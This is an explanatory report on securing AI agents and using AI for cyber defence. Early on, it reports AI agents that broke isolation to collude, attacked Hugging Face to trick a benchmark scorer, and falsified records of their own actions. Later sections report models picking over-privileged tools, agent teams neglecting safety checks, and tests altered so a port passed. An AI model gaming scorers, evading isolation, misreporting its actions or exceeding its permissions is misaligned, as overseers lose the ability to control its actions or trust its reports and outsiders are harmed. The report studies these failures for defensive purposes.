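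OpenAI was running the agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal answers. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group.

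Some agents also falsified records of their own actions. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool a check on how they had solved their tasks, but METR understands that OpenAI had never put that check in place.

The evidence about what the agents did is strong. METR had about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment for the work, although it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. But it had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to analyse the transcripts. The report is much less informative about which controls failed, because OpenAI and METR had agreed not to investigate how well the safeguards worked. The incident is also weak evidence of how often an office assistant would do something similar, because the agents were doing hacking exercises and the main model was an unusually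 persistent one that OpenAI used internally.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), like many others, ties security to the presence of an adversary, which does not fit this case well. This was plainly a security failure for Hugging Face, but for OpenAI it began as a safety failure, since no adversary had taken over the agents.

The five categories cover most of what happened. The agencies' behaviour category includes *specification gaming*, in which an agent satisfies a goal as stated but defeats its purpose. Tricking a scorer is a clear example. The failed isolation belongs under design, the agents' cooperation under structure, and the false records under accountability. The agencies also recommend denying agents write access to logs and testing whether they can get past communication barriers.

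Their description of "rogue agents" fits OpenAI's problem less well, because it concerns agents that someone has compromised, possibly through stolen credentials or tampering with suppliers. An organisation could block every route it lists and still have the same problem.

The email calculation would not cover this risk either, because there was no hostile input to count. The agents' failures were also not independent. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. If each agent had an independent 1% chance of joining, an owner would have expected about five to do so.

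An organisation that runs many agents should include in its threat model the possibility that they will act together against outsiders. This doesn't seem to require a sixth category. The worst-case assumption about models already allows for it, if the organisation applies that assumption to the whole group and counts harm to outsiders.

### When responsibility falls between agents

The agents that attacked Hugging Face went far beyond their tasks. A team of agents can also fail because each agent does only its own part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

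In one experiment, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The researchers had made these goals incompatible, so the agents had to choose which one to miss. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 to catch 95% of cases. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500, which made the lowest possible average $1,445.

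The share of sepsis cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of Claude Mythos Preview agents built it than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. In a second experiment, agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't infer how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

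Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, psychology's term for the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, notice that it was missing patients, or fix it when they did notice.

Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it, so these three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap. In the news experiment, they consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

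Such an analysis can't rule out that something else caused both the behaviours and the scores. The direct experiments are better evidence. When the project manager had to name a safety lead with authority to change any file, the teams' sepsis scores rose by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. This is a reason for caution about the agencies' recommendation, in the May guidance, that several agents approve actions of moderate risk. The experiments did not test that arrangement, and all the models were from Anthropic, which also employs some of the researchers. But organisations should not assume that a second agent's approval is an independent check.

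The same problem could create ordinary vulnerabilities. For example, eight agents might each write a sound part of a website while none checks whether unauthorized users can access the customer database.

### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

Least privilege is the rule that a program or person gets only the access its task requires. Most agent systems break this rule from the start. *PRISM* (2026) points out that they usually grant permission once per session and offer the model every tool on the connected servers, so they don't have to decide on permissions while the agent works.

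There is a practical reason for this: owners often don't know in advance what access a task will need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which an owner can still apply the rule. For the meeting agent, they might work as follows:

- **Tools:** the agent can see the calendar tools but not the payment tools.
- **Steps:** it can create a meeting only when the current step calls for one.
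- **Details:** it can invite Alice and Bob but nobody outside the company.
- **Data:** it receives the hours when Bob is free but not the titles of his appointments.
- **Delegation:** a sub-agent that looks for a room receives no access to anyone's calendar.

Software has to enforce limits on agents' permissions, because models do not reliably choose the least powerful tool themselves. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any one of which was enough to complete it. Six models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30% of tasks. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%.

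The models were more likely to choose high-privilege tools after temporary errors, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in only five tasks, but switched to a high-privilege tool in 13 tasks after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. Instructions to prefer low-privilege tools helped less once errors occurred. Newer models may do better, but the problem remains. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and an automated check stopped it.

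Tight limits also have drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which isolates an agent's tools from the rest of a computer, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. If limits block too much legitimate work, users will probably loosen them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that tests should therefore measure wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. Researchers have not agreed on such a test, so an owner can't easily compare how much security measures reduce the usefulness of different products.

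The agencies also recommend replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire when a job is complete. A stolen key that is valid for 15 minutes gives a thief about 35,000 times less time to use it than one valid for a year. Expiry does little against a confused deputy attack, because the attacker acts through the agent while its credentials are valid. It also would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. A token that worked only in the test environment would have protected the live database, even if it never expired.

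### Human approval

The agencies want a person to approve each harmful or hard-to-reverse action, such as deleting critical records, before an agent takes it. They add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

The main objection to relying on human approval is that people approve by habit. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

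An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped only six that the check would have allowed, so requiring both approvals would have blocked 89.6%. Anthropic was promoting the automated check, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. Still, the difference between the check and the testers is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

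Incident reports also suggest that user approval often fails in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that failures of user review had contributed to 105. Users had switched to automatic approval in 80 of these, and in 31 the request did not make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run a setup script does not show what the script will do.

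People caught more in a study of everyday tasks, where every request was in plain language. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. Participants who first set standing rules for categories such as spending money faced fewer requests, about 11 on average instead of 18, but their block rate was about 20 percentage points lower. This was mainly because they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the assistant's requests.

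Some of those approvals probably reflected what people wanted. Among participants who judged every action, 30 of 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Habit may matter more at work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. It recommends that approval requests state whether the user can undo the action.

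The invented email example roughly shows what approval is worth. With no check, the agent that can send and delete email has an expected loss of $50,000 a year. A reviewer who stops 13.6% of harmful actions reduces this to $43,200, and one who stops 59.6% reduces it to $20,200. An automated check that stops 89% reduces it to $5,500, which is still far above the $100 for an agent that can only read email. The catch rates come from different tasks, and a real attacker would try to make the request look routine.

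Automated checks also have weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic examples. The check missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People seem to examine some requests more closely than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of its individual permission requests.

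## How AI helps defenders

Security researchers weigh two kinds of benefit from deployed AI systems. One is general usefulness, such as translating letters, booking meetings or reading medical scans. The other is a direct contribution to security, such as finding a flaw before an attacker does.

### How usefulness enters the decision

An owner can put both benefits into one comparison. A system is worth deploying if

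*U* + *R* > *E* + *C*

where *U* is the value of the work it does in a year, *R* is the reduction in expected losses from attacks on the owner's other systems, *E* is the expected loss that the new system brings with it, and *C* is its running cost. For the email agent in the earlier example, *R* is zero, so the staff time it saves has to cover *E* and *C*. An agent that reads network logs does little other work, so nearly all its value has to come from *R*.

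*U* is usually the easiest of these to estimate, because a company can count the hours saved. *R* is much harder because it concerns attacks that did not happen. *E* should also include harm to outsiders, such as the person who lost a place on the gym's waiting list.

Rescorla considers AI far too powerful to abandon. He adds that people would keep finding new uses for today's models even if those models stopped improving. That is a good reason to plan for wide deployment, but it doesn't show that any particular system passes the test above.

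### How a model finds a flaw

Language models used to be poor at finding flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes two sets of tests. In one, a model's score on a standard benchmark fell from 68% to about 3% once researchers removed duplicated and wrongly labelled examples. In the other, renaming parts of a program changed GPT-4's verdict in about one case in six. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read risky code. The results showed some promise, but there were too many false alarms to extend the work.

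Those models are now several generations old, and in these trials they mostly assessed code just by reading it. Newer systems put the model in a harness, software that lets it write and run its own tests. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes one such system.

1. Engineers and automated signals pick out files worth searching. Each file goes to a model running on its own temporary virtual machine.
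2. The prompt tells the model, in essence, that this part of the code contains a bug and that it should find the bug and build a test case.
3. The model forms a hypothesis, writes an input that should trigger the bug, and runs it. If nothing goes wrong, the harness can dismiss the hypothesis.
4. Mozilla removes duplicates of known bugs and rates the severity of the rest.
5. Engineers write, review and test a fix, then ship it in a release.

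The third step deals with most of the false alarms, because engineers can reproduce a crash themselves. It should help less with flaws that cause no crash, such as the one in the gym's booking software that let a stranger cancel someone's place.

### The Firefox results

Firefox 148 fixed 22 security bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found. Firefox 150, in April 2026, fixed 271 whose discovery Mozilla credited to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, compared with roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla's staff found the other 111 using AI and other methods. Two of the bugs Mozilla has publicly described were 15 and 20 years old.

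The severity of the 271 vulnerabilities was unclear at first. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* noted that only three entries in the official advisory credited Claude, and suggested that many of the rest were minor. Mozilla later explained that it groups bugs found by its own staff under collective entries. It rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low.

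Mozilla gives a high rating to bugs that ordinary browsing could trigger, judging by symptoms such as a memory error. It generally doesn't build an exploit to check whether an attacker could use the bug. The 180 bugs with this rating are serious, but Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, so an attacker usually needs to combine several bugs to get into someone's computer.

Mozilla doesn't sell the model, but it worked with Anthropic, which does. Mozilla published 12 of the bug reports, so outsiders can judge a sample. Since its engineers had to fix each bug, the bug count is better evidence of practical value than a benchmark score. It is weaker evidence of how much of the improvement came from Mythos itself, because Mozilla credits both better models and its own better methods, and nobody ran an older model through the same process on the same code.

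The model's failures also showed that one design change in Firefox had blocked a whole family of attacks, including ones nobody had yet written. Researchers had previously escaped the browser's sandbox by tampering with certain shared objects in its most privileged process, and Mozilla had responded by making those objects unchangeable. Its logs showed the model trying this route many times without success.

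Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* goes further and argues that software flaws are finite and that defenders can now find them all. Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, which supports the view that the model searches faster rather than finding a new kind of flaw. But the number of flaws can still grow because developers keep adding code, and Mozilla warns that AI-written programs may become too complex for people to understand. Attackers can also search with similar models, and whether they gain more than defenders is a separate question.

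### The OpenSSL results

Much of the internet relies on the OpenSSL library for encryption, and experts have examined it for decades. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, says its system found all 12 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced in January 2026. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) endorsed the result as an example of AI security research that works.

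OpenSSL's own record, *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, confirms most of this. It credits AISLE's staff with all 12 discoveries, one of them jointly with an outside researcher. OpenSSL rated one flaw high severity, one moderate and ten low. The high-severity flaw let an attacker overflow a fixed space in memory by sending a message with an oversized field, before OpenSSL had checked any key. This could crash the program or possibly let the attacker run code. One low-severity flaw could only cause a crash, and only in programs that used a rarely needed time-stamping feature.

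The record names people and does not mention AI, so the only evidence that an autonomous system made the discoveries is AISLE's own account. The company's founders have an obvious interest in that claim, but OpenSSL had no commercial reason to accept false reports. *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* (Fort) also credits the company with finding five of the seven flaws announced in April, and says that half of its findings shipped with fixes it had written. In January, AISLE's staff wrote or co-wrote five of the 12 fixes, and other developers wrote the fixes for the two most serious flaws.

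These figures cover only what the search found. To judge how much work it created for the maintainers, one would also need to know how many of AISLE's reports were wrong.

### Finding and patching without people

The AI Cyber Challenge was a more controlled test, because the organisers knew where many of the flaws were. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final in August 2025. Systems from seven teams worked on open-source programs for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language model credits. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. Most were inspired by old flaws but newly written, so that a model could not recall the answer from its training data.

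According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws. The patched flaws are 68% of those planted and 80% of those found. The announcement at one point gives 68% as the share of found flaws that were patched, and Ghanem repeats the error.

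DARPA also put the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, even a correct judgement on someone else's bug report. The seven teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws. That figure is too high for a single system, since the teams duplicated one another's work and also searched for real flaws, but it leaves out the cost of two years of development.

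Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the results with access to the competition's full database. Although the group includes contestants and organisers, its account is more critical than DARPA's. They count 25 real flaws, compared with DARPA's 18. They also measured what older methods would have achieved. Under ideal conditions, an ordinary set of fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes, found 34 of the 63 planted flaws.

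The teams found 22 flaws that the fuzzers could not, largely thanks to language models. Triggering some of these flaws required a properly structured PDF file or text in a particular encoding, which random changes almost never produce. A fair estimate of what AI added to discovery is therefore closer to 22 flaws than to 54.

Reliability mattered more than sophistication. The systems that came second and third stopped working partway through, and the one that came last produced more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that used only basic techniques but ran reliably would have finished in the top three.

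### When a patch passes its tests and is still wrong

A patching system typically looks for the cause of a crash, writes a patch, rebuilds the program, and reruns the input that caused the crash. It also runs the project's own tests to check that nothing else has broken, but a patch can pass all these checks and still be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues showed this with two simpler agents that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They gave the agents an input that triggered each planted flaw, then had two reviewers examine the patches that passed every automatic check. The reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's. Some patches limited how many times a loop could run instead of fixing the error that made it endless. Another stopped a crash in an image library but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. The model fees were about $340, and the manual review took two person-weeks.

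The competition systems varied widely on the same measure.

| Team | Final score | Share of patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 31.7% |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 100% |

The low accuracy figures come mostly from bursts of bad submissions on one or two programs. A team could finish third with two-thirds of its patches wrong, because the rules penalised inaccuracy less than a maintainer who had to read the patches would. The more accurate systems tested each patch against several crashing inputs, ran a fuzzer on the patched program, or had a model criticise the result.

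Models have improved a great deal since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these error rates probably overstate the problem today. But a better model doesn't by itself improve the project's tests, and a person or some other check still has to catch the wrong patches that pass them.

### From a report to an installed fix

Mozilla writes that, until recently, AI-generated bug reports to open-source projects were mostly known as unwanted "slop", because anyone could produce a plausible report in seconds and a maintainer might need hours to refute it. The widely used download tool curl stopped offering rewards for bug reports early in 2026 after a flood of such reports. AISLE reported five genuine flaws to curl in the same period, so ignoring every AI-generated report would have been a mistake.

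Better models reduce the number of false reports but increase the number of true ones, which take longer to deal with. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and the company describes long days over several months. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. A volunteer who gives a project five hours a week and needs an hour to check each report can check five reports a week, with no time left to fix anything.

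A finder can help by sending a working test and a proposed patch with the report, as AISLE often does, though the maintainer still has to review the patch. Another option is to give maintainers the tools directly, and DARPA arranged for all seven finalists to publish their systems. Zhang and colleagues caution that these systems ran on large rented clusters at hundreds of dollars per program, whereas a small project needs something cheap that runs on one machine.

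A fix protects users only after they install it. Mozilla normally keeps the details of a bug private for several months after fixing it, partly because some users update slowly. OpenSSL had to fix its high-severity flaw in five version lines, and the operator of each affected server then had to install the right update. Counts of fixed flaws therefore measure how many fixes developers have written, and many computers may still lack those fixes.

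The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) states that finding vulnerabilities does not in itself improve an organisation's security. It suggests using AI to decide which patches to install first, based on how severe each flaw is, whether an exploit exists, and how much damage an attack would do to that organisation.

### Rewriting old code in safer languages

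Defenders can also remove a whole class of flaws by rewriting a program in a different language. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) gives an example in C. A program sets aside space for an eight-character password, next to a marker that records whether the password was correct. C doesn't check the length of the input, so an attacker can type a long string that overwrites the marker, and the program lets them in without the password.

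Wallach attributes roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows to memory errors in C and C++. The programming language Rust prevents these errors, mostly by rejecting dangerous code before it runs. Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of code by hand would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line.

Wallach manages DARPA's TRACTOR programme, which aims to automate the translation of C code into Rust. According to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*, the goal is code as good as a skilled Rust developer would write, and a team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the results. Six groups began work in June 2025, using different mixtures of machine learning and traditional program analysis. When Wallach reported on them in early 2026, they had worked only on small programs written for the purpose, and he thought it was too early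 to name winners.

He thinks translating the old program is easier than proving that the new one does the same job. Old programs often have few tests and no written specification, so nobody can say which of their quirks other software depends on. If a C program crashes when the user leaves out an argument, a faithful translation would crash too, but a sensible one would handle the missing argument, so somebody has to decide which is correct.

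A much larger translation has since taken place outside the programme. Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that, like C, leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he moved it to Rust in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He estimates that a small team would have needed a year. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used.

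1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers into a guide.
2. Claude worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which Rust requires the programmer to make explicit.
3. After a trial on three files, 64 copies of Claude translated all 1,448 in parallel.
4. For each change, at least two other copies looked for errors. They saw the new code but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it.
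5. Claude fixed the compiler's errors and then worked through Bun's test suite, which contains about a million checks.

The reviewers caught real mistakes. In one case, the translated code freed memory that another component was still using. The code compiled without errors or warnings, although the rewrite was meant to prevent exactly this kind of mistake.

Rust allows memory errors in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler relaxes some of its rules. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) limits Rust's guarantee to code that contains no unsafe blocks and depends on none. A forum thread, *AI and Rust triggers*, quotes a count of 10,428 unsafe blocks across 736 files in the new Bun. Sumner plans to reduce the number gradually. While unsafe blocks remain, Rust can prevent memory errors in part of Bun's code, but its guarantee does not cover all of it.

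Critics also complained that some old tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass, according to heise online's *AI Porting*. This complaint matters more than the count of unsafe blocks, because the tests are the main evidence that the two versions behave alike. Sumner had said he would use the same test suite throughout. Still, the new version was soon widely used. Willison (2026) found in July that it was already running inside Claude Code on his machine.

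Bun was an unusually good candidate because its tests did not depend on the language it was written in and its creator supervised the work. Much of the C code that TRACTOR is meant to replace has neither advantage.

### When the same model writes and checks

Nobody could read a million new lines of Bun in 11 days, so the review depended on other copies of the model that wrote them. Ghanem explains why such a review may be weaker than it looks. Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the writer leaves a flaw in task *x*, and *t*(*x*) the chance that the reviewer misses it. If the two err independently on any single task, the share of tasks in which a flaw gets through is

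E[*b* · *t*] = E[*b*] · E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

where E is the average over all tasks and the last term, the covariance, is positive when writer and reviewer find the same tasks hard.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 tasks are hard. The writer leaves a flaw in half of the hard tasks and in none of the easy ones, or 5% overall. The reviewer would miss half of the flaws in hard tasks and none in easy ones, which also averages 5% across all tasks. So 25 flaws per 1,000 tasks will get through. Multiplying the two averages gives only 2.5, which is too low because the writer and the reviewer both do worst on the same tasks.

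An organisation can measure how far an AI reviewer shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the code by planting flaws from another source and comparing how often the reviewer misses them with how often it misses the writer's own. Ghanem calls the effect a hypothesis where one family of models writes, defends and attacks the same software, since nobody has measured all three together. Human programmers share blind spots too. Compilers and fuzzers help because they don't learn from the same examples as the model, although they only catch the kinds of fault they were built for.

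### Sorting alerts and responding to incidents

Large organisations have security operations centres, where analysts watch for intrusions. Their software raises far more alerts than they can read. An AI system can combine records from computers, accounts and networks, close the alerts that look harmless, and rank the rest by importance.

Using AI to filter security alerts can help analysts find more attacks, but it can also hide some. Suppose a centre gets 10,000 alerts a day, of which ten are real, and its analysts can examine 500. If they chose at random, they would find on average one real attack every two days. A tool that passes on 90% of real alerts and 1% of false ones would leave them about 109 to read, including nine real attacks. They would then find nine attacks a day, but nobody would examine the tenth. An attacker who learns which alerts the tool closes can make sure that theirs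 is always among them.

Once analysts confirm an intrusion, AI can assemble the logs into an account of what happened, propose steps to contain it, and draft updates for managers. During recovery, it can suggest an order for restoring systems and compare each one with a known good state. The Australian Signals Directorate lists these uses but gives no measured results for them. There is therefore much less evidence for AI in security operations than for AI in finding flaws. The directorate advises buyers to ask vendors for figures from real operations, such as detection times and false alarm rates, and then to test the product in their own environment with noisy data and deliberate attacks.

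### Guidance for defensive agents, and why attackers want them

On 24 July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the models had found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted. It took this as a sign that such systems could also help defenders. It called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defence and repeated its advice to start with low-risk uses.

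Under its longer, more specific guidance, a defensive agent may act alone only when the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible, such as blocking one suspicious address for an hour. As with other agents, a person should approve high-impact actions, including restoring a system from an earlier copy. People should also check the agent's findings against the evidence and remain accountable for the result.

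These rules matter more for a defensive agent than for most others because it often has the right to block connections, disable accounts or change security settings, so an attacker who controls it can lock out the defenders. It also has to read what attackers write, such as the log entries in the earlier example, phishing emails and malicious files. An office assistant might be able to ignore email from strangers, but a defensive agent has to examine suspicious material as part of its job.

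In one of the directorate's scenarios, a model with "relatively broad permissions" studies an organisation's network, accounts and known weaknesses, and works out how an intruder could combine several small flaws into a serious attack. The analysis helps defenders decide what to fix, but anyone who stole it could use it as a plan of attack. The broad permissions also conflict with the directorate's own advice to give AI tools minimal privileges. An organisation could reduce the conflict by letting the model read a copy of the data on an isolated machine, with no permission to change anything, and by deleting the analysis once the flaws are fixed.

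The directorate also wants organisations to rehearse how they would keep operating if the tool failed or an attacker took control of it. A centre that has dismissed half its analysts because the tool sorts the alerts may not have enough staff to sort them if it has to switch the tool off.

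## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers can use the same kinds of models as Mozilla and other defenders to search for flaws. Security researchers disagree about which side gains more from AI, partly because they measure the gain differently.

### The offence–defence balance and marginal risk

The offence–defence balance is the relative advantage of attackers and defenders, given the tools both have. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, emphasises the ratio of the resources each side needs to succeed. If an attacker can break into a company for $10,000 and the company would have to spend $100,000 to prevent it, the balance favours the attacker by ten to one.

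The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from the study of war, where a rule of thumb holds that an invading force must be three times as large as the defending one. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reports that scholars have reached no consensus on whether attackers have the advantage in computer networks, though many people believe they do. Estimates of what offensive operations cost differ by a factor of about a million. Lohn adds that the balance can also refer to things other than cost, such as the damage attackers do, the influence a small country gains by threatening a larger one, or the inconvenience of remembering thirty passwords. A new technology may change one of these without changing the others.

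Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds to what was possible without it. Rescorla applies this idea to weapons of mass destruction. A model that explains the published literature may add little nuclear risk, because two physicists once designed a plausible nuclear weapon using only that literature, and nuclear material is much harder to get than a design. He thinks a model's help might matter more for chemical and biological weapons, which require difficult laboratory techniques.

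General progress in AI does not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more, or how much risk a model adds (its marginal risk). A model's score on a hacking test measures what the model can do, but the balance between attackers and defenders also depends on who uses it, against which systems, and how quickly the other side responds. Marginal risk depends on what attackers could do before. A model that breaks into an unpatched server in ten minutes adds little risk if free tools could already do it as quickly, but a great deal if the job used to take an expert a week.

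### The case that attackers gain first

In the National Academies report of June 2026, Bliss, England and Vigna argue that attackers are likely to gain more in the near term. AI speeds up the steps of an attack, such as studying a target, finding a flaw and deceiving staff. Defensive work is harder to speed up because it often requires coordination across teams, and a careless change can disrupt the service it was meant to protect. Defenders also have to protect everything, because an attacker needs only one flaw.

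AI can hurt defenders even when it speeds up both sides, if it speeds up attackers more. In a hypothetical case, attackers need 20 days to exploit a newly public flaw. Eighteen of those days are technical work that AI can speed up tenfold, and the other two can't be shortened. A hospital and its software supplier need 30 days to protect themselves. They spend five writing a fix, which AI also speeds up tenfold, and 25 testing and installing it, which AI doesn't speed up. With AI, the attackers need about 4 days and the defenders about 26, so the hospital is exposed for about 22 days instead of 10.

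| | Attackers ready after | Hospital safe after | Hospital exposed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 days | 30 days | 10 days |
| With AI on both sides | 3.8 days | 25.5 days | 21.7 days |

There is good evidence that AI speeds up some steps of an attack. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes how, in the second quarter of 2026, someone used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in less than six hours. Withers notes that sophisticated attacks have taken months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, which he thinks limited their role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. He expects AI to remove this limit if it can carry out whole operations alone. The six-hour theft is weak evidence that it can do so against a well-defended target, because the credentials were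 stolen in bulk from many systems.

The claim that defence is hard to speed up is more convincing for installing fixes than for writing them. DARPA's contest showed that AI can write patches quickly, but a hospital may still need weeks to check that a patch doesn't interfere with its equipment. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* attributes some of the delay to slow and costly compliance processes, which organisations and regulators could change. It would be harder for them to change the unequal consequences of mistakes, which Withers also emphasises. If an attacker's tool crashes a server, the attacker can move on to another victim, but a company whose tool crashes its own server loses the use of it.

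Whether one flaw is enough depends on how the defender has built the system. Lohn collected nine arguments for an attacker advantage, including that attackers need only one success, and nine for a defender advantage, including that attackers must get through every layer of defence. These two points can both be true. Suppose a company has 50 systems on the internet and an attacker has an independent 1% chance of breaking into each. The attacker has a 39% chance of breaking into at least one, or 64% if AI doubles the chance for each system. If the attacker instead has to get through three layers in turn, with a 20% chance at each, the attack works 0.8% of the time, or 6.4% if AI doubles the chance at every layer.

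Layers therefore keep the total risk much lower, but AI multiplies the remaining risk by eight, compared with less than two in the first case. Layers also fail together more often than this calculation assumes, because one stolen administrator password may get an attacker through all three.

### The case for defenders in the long run

Holley of Mozilla argues that flaws are finite and that defenders can now find them all. Attackers had the edge until recently, Holley explains, because automated tools missed many bugs that experts could find by reading code. An attacker could put months of expert labour into finding one such bug, but Mozilla could not afford the same labour for every part of Firefox. Mozilla never expected to eliminate attacks, so it tried to make them too expensive for all but the richest attackers. If a model can find whatever an expert can, Mozilla can search the whole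 browser cheaply, and attackers gain much less from months of work.

Defenders can also see more of their own systems than attackers can. The National Academies report envisages AI that continuously checks an organisation's software, network and logs against a shared, current picture of all three. An outsider would have to discover much of this information step by step, and might set off an alarm by doing so. The Irregular Warfare Initiative adds that security companies can train defensive models on data from all their clients. Defenders have less of an advantage with open-source software, because attackers can read the code too.

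Defenders may also get better models first, as Mozilla did with Claude Mythos Preview. Rescorla replies that this early access makes Firefox a poor guide to what will happen elsewhere. Most defenders don't have it, and providers can't reserve these abilities for defenders because open-weight models already have some of them. Attackers have similar tools, are likely to find the same flaws, and can exploit them before patches reach users. As evidence of this overlap, he points out that software maintainers already get duplicate reports from researchers who use language models. Those researchers are not attackers, but an attacker with the same model would probably find much the same flaws.

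Rescorla accepts that Holley may eventually be right, so they disagree mainly about the years before then. England takes a similar position. In *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, Galvin (2026) quotes him as calling the short-term outlook "concerning" and the longer-term one "cautiously optimistic", and as saying that the main task is to shorten the time between the two.

Withers argues that the interval might last because the most powerful AI abilities increasingly require a lot of computing each time someone uses them. If a thorough search of one program costs $10,000, a company with 500 programs would have to spend $5 million to search them all, while an attacker could pick one and spend $10,000. The argument is strongest for software a company wrote for itself. When thousands of companies use the same program, its supplier can pay for one search that protects them all if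 they install the fixes.

### Why patching speed matters

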